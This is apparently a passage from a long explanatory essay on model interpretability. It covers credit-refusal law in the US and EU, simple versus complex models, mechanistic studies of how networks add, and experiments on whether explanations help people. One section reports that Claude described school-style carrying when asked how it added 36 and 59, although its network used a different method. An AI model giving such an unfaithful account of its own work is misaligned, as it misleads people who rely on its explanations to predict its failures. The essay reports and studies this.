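Koriche and Bounia cite proofs that finding the best short set is "NP-hard" for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that no one has been able to solve quickly, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. Finding a set guaranteed to be even roughly as short as possible is also NP-hard for both kinds of model.

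Some of the questions on an applicant's path through a decision tree may have made no difference to the outcome, and finding the smallest set of answers that determined it can take far more work than answering every question on the path. This result is surprising because people usually think of decision trees as readable.

These proofs concern the worst cases, so they don't rule out methods that do well on the models lenders use. Even when a computer can find the shortest complete reason, it may be too long for people to follow. Koriche and Bounia say that complete reasons are frequently too large to be practical, and they cite psychological research in which people could typically handle only four or five interacting variables at once. Even five inputs with ten possible values each have 100,000 combinations.

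Koriche and Bounia's own result, which concerns the model as a whole, is more encouraging. They average the relevance of each set of inputs over all possible cases and look for the small set that does most to determine the model's outputs. In their loan example, income alone may explain one refusal, but income and the debt ratio are both needed to sort applicants into groups that get consistent decisions. They prove that if the set is small, a computer can find a nearly optimal one in a manageable time, using only the model's outputs for cases the computer chooses.

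The method identifies the inputs that matter most but not the rule that connects them to the decision. The proof also assumes that the inputs vary independently, which income and debts usually don't.

### Reasons for refusal in US law

US law adopted short, outcome-based explanations long before learned models were common in lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that turns someone down must give "specific reasons". Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons, and a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A sample form lists 24 possible reasons, such as "no credit file" and "length of employment". Most lenders use the form's wording because using it properly protects them from claims that they broke the rule.

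The Federal Reserve Board thought that giving an applicant more than four reasons was unlikely to help. It also said that lenders did not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. So the man with eight deductions could learn that he had spent too little time in his job, but not how long would be enough.

Congress wanted the notices to teach people how to get credit and to discourage discrimination. They help some applicants get credit more than others. Someone with no credit file can see what to do, while someone whose letter lists "length of employment" may only be able to wait. The notices do less to discourage discrimination, because each applicant sees only her own result. She cannot tell from it whether the lender refuses women more often than men, or how much weight the lender gives to any factor.

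Selbst and Barocas think the law is probably also why credit models have stayed fairly simple. Many lenders let each input affect the score in only one direction, so that a better payment record, for instance, can never lower it. They can then compare an applicant with an ideal customer, rank the inputs by how far she falls short, and print the top four as the reasons for the decision.

Federal guidance on how these rules apply to learned models is no longer in effect. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covered notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and a later circular covered the proper use of the sample forms. The bureau lists both in *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew on 12 May 2025 while it reviewed all its guidance. The bureau said the withdrawals were not necessarily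 final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*.

The duty to give reasons comes from the 1974 Act, so withdrawing the circulars did not end it. But lenders that use learned models no longer have the bureau's guidance on how to comply.

### A phone contract in Austria

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Selbst and Barocas read this as a demand for a logic-based explanation. In 2018, though, nobody knew how much a company would have to disclose, and scholars were arguing over whether the GDPR created a right to explanation at all.

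The EU's Court of Justice answered part of that question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she wanted to know more. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, adds that her credit score was good.

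An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give a woman meaningful information about the logic of its automated decision-making, or a sufficient reason why it couldn't. When she tried to enforce that ruling, another Austrian court had to decide what the company should hand over, and it asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, says the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to give her a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm is not sufficiently concise and intelligible. According to *Credit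 reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, a detailed description of every step would not be enough either.

The Court therefore rejected the most complete logic-based explanation, the formula that specifies how the model turns data into a score. The purpose of the right is to let people understand and challenge a decision, and a formula that a customer can't read doesn't help them do either.

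A lender with eight fixed deductions could easily meet this standard by listing the factors, the points and the pass mark, and saying which changes would have been enough to pass. It is much less clear what a company could say about a model with 300 interacting inputs. A simplified copy might be intelligible, but the principles "actually applied" are those of the model, so a customer could object that the copy describes different principles. The ruling may push companies toward models they can describe, as the notice rules seem to have done in the United States.

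### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU has since added a second right, in *Article 86* of the EU AI Act. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This is closer to the US approach than the GDPR is, because it covers the main elements of one decision.

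Under *Article 113* of the Act, most provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules for classifying them. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers, which include those used in credit assessment. So the right appears to be in force already, but it may have little effect until the classification rules it depends on apply.

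### Does the lender need the complex model?

These compromises would be unnecessary if a short, readable model could do the same job. The common view has been that readable models are less accurate, because a model that can use more variables and more relationships between them can capture more of a complicated world. Selbst and Barocas note that researchers have criticised this view for lacking a rigorous definition of interpretability and relying on few empirical studies.

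The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known opponent of the common view. In a 2019 article that Babic and Cohen cite, she argued that for high-stakes decisions, designers should stop trying to explain black-box models and build "inherently interpretable" ones instead. One of her reasons is that an explanation will be wrong about some of the people it is meant to help unless it matches the model perfectly, in which case nobody would need the original model.

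This argument would matter little if readable models were usually much less accurate. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr studied when there is likely to be a simple model as accurate as a complex one. Many different models often predict almost equally well on the same data, and researchers call these models a *Rashomon set*. Semenova and her co-authors argued that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model.

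The loan model with a single weight shows why. If any weight between 0.68 and 0.77 predicts about equally well, the lender can choose 0.7 or 0.75 and lose almost no accuracy. If only weights between 0.7312 and 0.7313 predict that well, the lender can't use a round number. Before searching for a simple model, a lender can compare several very different training methods on its records. If they reach similar accuracy, the set of models that predict about equally well is probably large.

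*Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason a simple model may even be better. It considers a linear model and a flexible one, both trained in one place and used in another. Both learn a straight-line pattern that holds in both places, but the flexible model also learns a curve or a jump that was present where it trained.

Suppose the jump adds 10 points to a patient's predicted risk at the first hospital. The flexible model adds 10 points at the second hospital too, and the linear model adds none. Which model is closer depends on the actual size of the jump at the second hospital.

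| True jump at the second hospital | Squared error of the linear model | Squared error of the flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 16 | 36 |
| 5 points | 25 | 25 |
| 7 points | 49 | 9 |

The linear model does better when less than half of the jump carries over. Lin and colleagues prove that the same threshold applies to nonlinear patterns in general if performance is measured by average squared error, the inputs have the same distribution in both places, and the linear part of the pattern stays the same.

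Curved relationships can be hard to learn from imperfect records. Suppose a test result has a correlation of 0.7 with a patient's true health, and both follow a bell curve. In the recorded data, the straight-line part of the link between health and outcome shrinks to 0.7 of its real size, the second-order part to 0.49, and the third-order part to 0.34. The link stays curved, but its bends are harder to tell from noise.

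This proof covers only idealised models, and it doesn't show how often real patterns fail to carry over. Lin and colleagues also stress that a simple model can still learn some false patterns. The asthma rule lowered the predicted risk by a fixed amount based on a yes-or-no input, so a linear model could have learned it as easily as a neural network, and the rule would have been just as dangerous.

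Some practical evidence supports Rudin, including the accuracy of Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model. Penalizing complexity can also make a model more accurate, by stopping it from learning accidents of the training data. But Babic and Cohen argue that in some cases, in medicine and elsewhere, the most accurate algorithms cannot be built in an interpretable form. They would rather have people accept that tradeoff openly than rely on post hoc explanations. Selbst and Barocas think that credit and insurance firms, which have kept their models simple for decades, may have given up some accuracy to do so.

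The answer probably depends on the inputs. A lender's records include things like income and missed payments, which people already understand, so a short rule can refer to them directly. Burrell's digit network receives only pixels, and no short rule about individual pixels would pick out an 8. Nobody has written a page of rules that can hold a conversation either. For records like a lender's, it seems reasonable to expect a firm to try a simple model first and show how much accuracy it would lose by using one.

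A readable model can still be nonintuitive, as the one-line browser rule was. Selbst and Barocas observe that when Rudin and her colleagues built readable models to predict which offenders would be arrested again, they used only inputs with an obvious link to the outcome. Without that restriction, the models might have been simple enough to inspect but too strange to make sense of.

### Opacity as a firm's choice

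Firms may have reasons to prefer models that outsiders can't follow. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the debate has focused too much on technical opacity and too little on opacity that firms choose. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent who is supposed to act for a principal can serve himself instead, because the principal can't see what he is doing. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the organisations that make decisions about people as, to varying degrees, its agents.

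Organisations usually defend secrecy as a way to prevent gaming and protect trade secrets. Both concerns can be genuine, and Kroll's rule about well-dressed borrowers would be easy to game. But secrecy would also hide a biased or carelessly built model, whose exposure would embarrass the organisation asking for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg mention a system Amazon developed to screen job applicants' CVs that systematically disadvantaged women.

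Cofone and Strandburg define gaming narrowly, as behaviour that gets people a result they don't deserve. A borrower who learns that missed payments count against her and starts paying on time has become a better risk, so she isn't gaming the model. They also cite research by Qiaochu Wang and colleagues, who found that publishing a model can improve its predictions even if people try to game it.

They want regulators to stop treating disclosure as all or nothing. Applicants, regulators and competitors use information differently, so a firm could give a regulator details that it withholds from its rivals. The Court of Justice took a similar view of trade secrets in the Austrian case. It ruled that a company claiming its information is secret must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. It also ruled that national law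 may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved.

Even a firm whose model is truly inscrutable can usefully disclose what data it trained the model on and what its main design choices were. Cofone and Strandburg think it can ordinarily do so without helping anyone game the system. These disclosures are much of what Selbst and Barocas want developers to document.

Cofone and Strandburg would start with a system's errors when deciding whether a firm should have to reveal more about it. A regulator would check how often the system wrongly refuses people, how often it wrongly accepts them, and whether these rates differ between social groups. If one kind of error were much more common than the other, or if errors fell mainly on one group, the law would presume that the firm must disclose more unless it could justify not doing so. A regulator can count errors without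 understanding the model, and publishing the counts reveals no secrets.

The proposal would be harder to apply to lending than to some other decisions. A lender finds out when it has approved someone who doesn't repay, but it rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To measure wrongful refusals directly, it would have to lend to some applicants its model rejects and see whether they repay.

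## What researchers find when they inspect networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a network reaches its answers by examining its internal activity. They can record the number that every unit produces for any input, but a list of those numbers explains little by itself. So they look for a pattern in the numbers, guess what it does, and test the guess by altering the pattern. If the guess is right, deleting the pattern should make the network's answers worse, and replacing it with the pattern from a different input should change the answer in a way the researchers can predict.

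Arithmetic is a good place to start, because everyone agrees on the answers and most people learned the same written method at school. That makes it fairly easy to check whether a network adds the way a person does.

### A small network that adds by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers from 0 to 112 the way a clock adds hours, except that the count starts again at 113 instead of after 12. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too.

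One network learned to add numbers in a system where counting starts again from 0 at 113. It placed each number at an angle on a circle, like a mark on a clock face, and added two numbers by adding their angles. Starting again at 113 needed no extra step, because a turn of 370 degrees ends in the same place as a turn of 10 degrees.

The network works with the sine and cosine of each angle, which it can combine with a formula from school trigonometry:

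cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The score is highest, at 1, when the two angles match.

A single circle would barely separate the right answer from the numbers next to it. With 113 marks, adjacent numbers are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and an answer that is wrong by 1 would score 0.998. The network uses five circles, with the numbers spread differently on each. Going up by 1 means moving 14 marks around the first circle and 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks around the others. An answer that is wrong by 1 then scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all five circles counted equally (in the real network some count for more), the right answer would total 5 and an answer that is wrong by 1 would total about −2.

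Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting circular patterns from the network. Without the five circles, the network did no better than chance. When they instead deleted all the other circular patterns they could have found, about 95% of the total, it did slightly better than before. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, which reduced its error on new pairs.

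Nanda and colleagues also watched the circles form. The circles grew gradually while the network still seemed only to be memorising. The network improved suddenly later, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Stein and Raidl mention this delayed improvement, and Nanda and colleagues can explain much of it, at least for this one small network.

Networks trained on the same task can learn other mechanisms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changing the training settings changed what the network learned. Some networks used only a few circles, while others used about one circle for every two numbers. The paper argues that all of these networks implement the same abstract algorithm, but someone who had studied one of them could not have assumed that the next would look the same.

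### 36 + 59 on a helix

A network trained only to add might learn methods that a general language model would never need. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights each, which had learned arithmetic from ordinary text. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The best, Llama 3.1-8B, got 98% right, and the other two about 80%.

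All three models represent a number by its position on a line, which gives its size, and on four circles, which have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, numbers return to the same place every ten steps, so 6, 36 and 96 share a position. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a helix.

To see how this could produce a sum, take 36 + 59. On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees. The 6 in 36 puts it at 216 degrees, and the 9 in 59 puts it at 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5.

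| Period of the circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it tells us about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or close to it |

In principle, the circle with period 100 could identify the number alone. But 94 and 96 are each only 3.6 degrees from 95 on that circle, so a little noise in the network would be enough to confuse them. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10. The large circle and the line therefore only have to give a rough size, such as the low nineties, and the small circles narrow it to 95.

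Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to check that the models use the helix. If a model is working on 12 + 59, for example, they replace its internal state for 12 with one calculated from the helix formula for 36, and measure how much the score for 95 (36 + 59) rises. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, this substitution had about 86% of the effect of putting in the complete state for 36. Using a smooth curve with as many adjustable terms had 37% of the effect. Deleting the helix did roughly as much damage as deleting the whole state.

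They could also follow the sum through GPT-J's layers. Layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They suspect the middle layers combine the two numbers' helices using the same trigonometric formula that Nanda and colleagues describe, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. The helix also seems to be an incomplete description of how these models handle numbers. For multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving a simple equation, a general statistical summary of the model's state worked better than the helix.

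### Claude's account of its own addition

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude adds two numbers. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), a philosophical paper that draws on many such studies, describes the researchers' findings. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway uses stored associations between sums and answers to estimate that the total is around 92. Another uses only the last digits to work out that the total ends in 5. Neither result is enough alone, but together they identify 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

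When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method taught at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and then add the tens. That method works, but Claude's network used a different one.

The mismatch isn't very surprising, given how language models learn. Their training text contains many explanations of carrying, so a model that imitates text well will produce one when asked. But no text describes the pathways inside the network, which training shaped only by rewarding right answers. Nothing in training forces the model's explanation to match those pathways.

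People who believed Claude's explanation that it adds by carrying would make bad guesses about where it might fail. They wouldn't expect it to forget a carry on 31 + 42, because there is nothing to carry. But Claude combines a rough estimate with the last digit, and the estimate can be wrong for any sum. If its estimate for 31 + 42 were off by more than 5, combining it with a last digit of 3 could give 63 or 83.

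Queloz and Beckmann think this reflects a general difference between language models and people. We usually assume that someone who can explain a procedure can also carry it out, and that the explanation describes what they do. They mention a study in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then ended a line with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When the researchers asked whether the two words rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't. Different parts of a network may support explaining, doing and checking, so success at one is weak evidence about the others. (Whether people can rely on the longer reasoning that models write before they answer is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

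### What month is six months after August?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. Researchers already knew that language models arrange the months in a circle, but the model does not find the answer by going halfway around it. Instead, it does the addition with circles whose periods suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, and it uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

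Researchers showed this by moving internal states between questions. If the model computes 14 on its way to February, its state partway through "6 + 8 =" should also work inside a question about months. With that state in place, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. In the other direction, the state from a month question made the model complete an ordinary sum with the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting as correct the odd cases where it gave 114 instead of 14. It never completed a sum with the name of a month.

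The model often gave the wrong month for questions like "twenty months after October". But when the researchers moved its state into an ordinary addition problem, it produced the correct total, 30 in this example, 63% of the time. The model could add, but then failed to convert the total back into a month. Anyone who saw only the wrong month would probably have concluded that it couldn't do the arithmetic.

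Most of the addition takes place in 28 units in one part of a single layer, about 0.2% of the units in that part. When Feucht and colleagues switched off those 28, accuracy on plain sums dropped from 95% to 24%. When they kept the 28 and switched off all the other units in that part of the layer, accuracy was still 86%.

The circle of months was easy to recognise in the network and matched how people think about the year, but the model did not use it at the point where it did the addition. Researchers who had only observed the network, without changing anything inside it, could easily have concluded that it did.

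Not all researchers agree that models like this one have an addition method. Some, whom both Kantamneni and Tegmark and Queloz and Beckmann cite, describe arithmetic in language models as a bag of rules of thumb, each of which works for a limited range of numbers. Individual units do look like rules of thumb. One of the 28, for example, responds most when the starting hour is a multiple of five and the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. But the units in its group each make a small contribution, and these add up to an arrow that points to the right place on the circle with period 5. The two descriptions may therefore be compatible, since what looks like a rule of thumb in one unit can be part of a general method when several units work together.

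Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that involve adding. They did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, or look at questions such as which month comes four months before July.

### Patterns in images that people can't see

A network that adds numbers on circles is using an unusual method, but it works with the same numbers that people use. Image networks can rely on information that people don't perceive. Researchers had known for years that changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to notice could make a network mistake a dog for a cat. Many took this for a malfunction. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these tiny changes contain patterns that really do help tell dogs from cats.

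"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers altered ordinary training pictures imperceptibly, so that an existing network would put each one in a wrong class, and then labelled each picture with that wrong class. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships marked as frogs. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal ones with correct labels. In one version, all the pictures from a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible animals and ships would have been wrong every time. The new network still got about 44% right on a standard test with ten classes, where guessing would get 10%.

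Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill* that year. The experiment also had a version in which the wrong labels were random, and Gabriel Goh found that some visible information had probably leaked into it. This did not explain the result with fixed labels. Preetum Nakkiran built imperceptible changes that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal pictures. Some of these changes are therefore bugs, although Ilyas and colleagues had shown that others are not.

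More recently, researchers have studied how much networks and people agree about which things are alike. In a common test, people and networks are given three pictures and pick the odd one out. Florian Mahner and colleagues reported in 2025 that an image network's choices depended more on visual properties, while people's depended more on what the objects were. The same year, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a network to imitate people's choices and used it to adjust other image networks. The adjusted networks agreed with people more often and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

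Training can therefore bring a network's judgements of similarity closer to ours, but the network may still reach its answers differently. For example, Llama's circle of months would score well on a test of which months are close together, but Llama doesn't use the circle to compute the sum.

### Steps that have names

Some of what goes on inside language models looks much more familiar. Queloz and Beckmann describe a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure. They asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. Claude suggested disturbed vision, which is a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that the researchers had not mentioned.

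The researchers found that the model went through steps a doctor would recognise. The symptoms activated internal features for preeclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other signs. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's suggestion changed to loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts, a rival diagnosis the network had also been representing. These results suggest that the model had learned more than which words tend to appear together.

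In July 2026 Anthropic published a much broader search for steps of this kind, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with a short summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The researchers looked for parts of a model's internal state that the model could put into words, whether or not it does so. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they averaged over a thousand varied texts to find the change to the internal state that would make the model more likely to produce that word, then or later. They could then use the model's internal state at any moment to list the words it was closest to producing.

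For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions that each required an unstated middle step, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

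The steps of a longer calculation could appear in order. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally 49. A person doing this calculation would write down the same numbers. The list does not show how the network got from 4 and 17 to 21. In other models, researchers have found circles and rough estimates at that step.

### What the words leave out

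The patterns that correspond to words never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal state, and only about 25 of them were active at a typical moment. The 10% figure doesn't measure how much these patterns affect the answer, so it doesn't show that 90% of the model's reasoning is hidden.

The researchers split the model's full representation of an unstated middle step, such as a country, into a part made of word patterns and a remainder. The word patterns accounted for only 10% to 15% of the representation, but swapping them changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the word patterns from changing in response. For questions like these, the small part that people can read mostly determines the answer.

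Other tasks hardly use that part. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so continuing in Spanish evidently doesn't depend on the pattern for the word.

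The same information can be readable in one task and unreadable in another. When Claude continues text with line breaks at a fixed width, it has to track each line's length. No numbers appeared among the word patterns while it did this, and tampering with number patterns didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number patterns appeared, Claude answered 46, and the same tampering changed its answer to 65. Many human skills are similar; a typist, for example, can find every key without looking and still struggle to say which letter is next to G.

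Suppressing the strongest word patterns in Claude shows roughly which abilities depend on them. Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was positive, and find a phrase in a text. It did much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets, and its accuracy on questions that required an intermediate step fell to near zero. It coped better with maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it did not have to hold every intermediate result internally.

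The method only finds concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it may miss ideas that take several words to express. Its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Swaps worked badly for small numbers. The researchers can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside its word patterns or their method misses the right patterns. Most of the experiments were on Anthropic's own models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect, though the company points readers to results for some open models.

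### Strange and still understandable

People can sometimes follow a mechanism that is unlike anything they do themselves. Nobody learns to add by turning angles, as this network does, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can check the steps. It is also fairly intuitive why the steps work, because the network's circle is like a clock, and clocks add in the same way.

A similar network that multiplies took longer to understand. Researchers who looked for circles in it found patterns at every frequency, which suggested that it used a less interpretable method than the network that adds. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that their analysis was unsuitable for multiplication. It arranged the numbers in the usual order, which suits addition. When the numbers are arranged in an order that suits multiplication, only a few clear patterns remain.

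A version in which numbers start again from 0 at 7 shows how this works. The numbers 1 to 6 can be arranged so that each is three times the one before: 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. (Three times 3 is 9, which becomes 2.) Counting from zero, 2 is in position 2 and 6 is in position 3. These positions add up to 5, and the number in position 5 is 5. This is the right answer, since 2 × 6 is 12, which also becomes 5. The network turns multiplication into addition, much as engineers did for centuries with tables of logarithms, and then adds on circles.

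This should make us cautious about calling a network impossible to understand just because nobody has understood it yet. But it doesn't show that every network uses a neat method that the right tool would reveal. Researchers knew which order to try from the mathematical theory of multiplication, and there is no such theory of who repays loans.

Arithmetic is also an easy case because researchers who know that a network adds angles can confirm mathematically that the method is correct. If they instead inspected a lender's network and found a clear internal feature for people who had installed their own web browser, they would still have the same puzzling browser rule. Inspecting a network can help people describe an inscrutable model, but it can't make a nonintuitive pattern in the data intuitive.

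Inspecting a network can still expose a bad rule, as reading the rules did in the pneumonia project. Queloz and Beckmann mention a language model that researchers had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It did this reliably, but when the researchers looked inside, they found that it relied partly on actors' names, because some actors appeared mostly in well-reviewed films in the training data. Replacing a name often reversed the model's classification. As with the snow behind the wolves, the problem was obvious once someone had pointed it out.

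### How much anyone has explained

The most complete explanation here is of a one-layer network that Nanda and colleagues trained to do a single kind of sum. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark narrowed addition down to about 4,600 units, 1% of the model's total. With only these working normally, the model could still complete 80% of the sums. Their formulas for what the units respond to recovered about three quarters of the units' performance, and the step that creates the sum remains unexplained. Their study covered only the addition of two numbers below 100, a tiny part of what even an old language model can do.

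The preeclampsia case covers even less, since it explains only one answer to one question. Anthropic's researchers built a simplified replacement for parts of the model and drew a graph of which features activated which. Such a graph starts with millions of connections, and researchers have to prune nearly all of them before anyone can read it. Whatever the replacement fails to capture goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. The graph is a post hoc explanation and, like the simplified copies of a lender's model, may not match the original, although researchers can check parts of it by interfering with the original.

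Queloz and Beckmann accept that the largest models are too complex to reverse-engineer in full. They think this matters less than it seems to, because deciding whether to trust a model with a particular task only requires evidence about that task. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a model's diagnoses depend on features that represent diseases, but it wouldn't need to know how the model writes sonnets.

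A single task may have several mechanisms behind it. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study that searched GPT-2, a small model by current standards, for a set of connections that was enough to perform a given task. The researchers repeated the search while discouraging it from reusing connections it had already found. Over twenty searches, they kept finding sets that overlapped very little. Three connections had seemed essential, but when the researchers ruled out any one of them, the model had another route that worked. A hospital that found a sound mechanism for diagnosis in its model would therefore also have to check that this mechanism had produced the particular diagnosis the doctor was considering.

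## Experiments on whether explanations help people

The researchers who worked out how networks add numbers had special tools and could alter a network to check their guesses. A doctor reading a risk score, or an applicant reading a refusal letter, gets only a short explanation and perhaps a few minutes to think about it. Researchers test what people can do with such explanations by giving them one and then setting them a task.

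Experiments use different measures of whether an explanation helps. With a loan officer who works with a model, researchers can test whether she predicts the model's output for the next applicant, notices its mistakes, or makes better lending decisions with the explanation than without it. They can also ask her whether she feels that she understands the model. A good result on one of these measures often comes without a good result on the others.

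### Pricing apartments with a model's help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. For all but one apartment, everyone who had a model also saw the same prediction.

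The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model, and only its presentation varied among them. Two of these groups had a model that used two of the eight variables, and the other two had one that used all eight. In each pair, one group could see the model's weights and the other saw only its predictions. The two-variable model started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The fifth group had no model.

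After ten practice apartments, people priced twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were meant to test whether people would notice a bad prediction. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not account for how odd this was, so it valued the three-bathroom apartment at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom.

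People who saw the two weights were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw all eight were the worst, behind even people who saw none. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, but they got the same result when they repeated the experiment.

For ordinary apartments, people given any of the models made more accurate estimates than people given none, though they would have done better still by copying the model's predictions. The researchers expected people to follow the simple, visible model more closely than the hidden model with eight variables, but found no difference. They had designed the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

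The most surprising result came from the traps, where people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who couldn't. For the real apartment with two bathrooms, people made better estimates without a model than with one, and seeing the weights made their estimates worse. The later experiments were designed to find out why.

| Experiment | People recruited | What the researchers changed | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the three-bathroom price? |
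|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | (the original design) | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment themselves before they heard about the model | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction, and half saw a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning; no difference found with it |

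The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction after seeing it. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway. People moved no further towards the predictions of the simple, visible model than towards those of the hidden one with eight variables. Calling the hidden model a human expert made no difference either.

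Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the strange number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, people had already studied each apartment on their own. In the fourth, the warning pointed out the odd combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. But the warning also asked people to consider this combination when making their predictions, so it may have worked by telling them to adjust the price rather than by getting them to notice the bathrooms.

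### New concepts slow readers more than length

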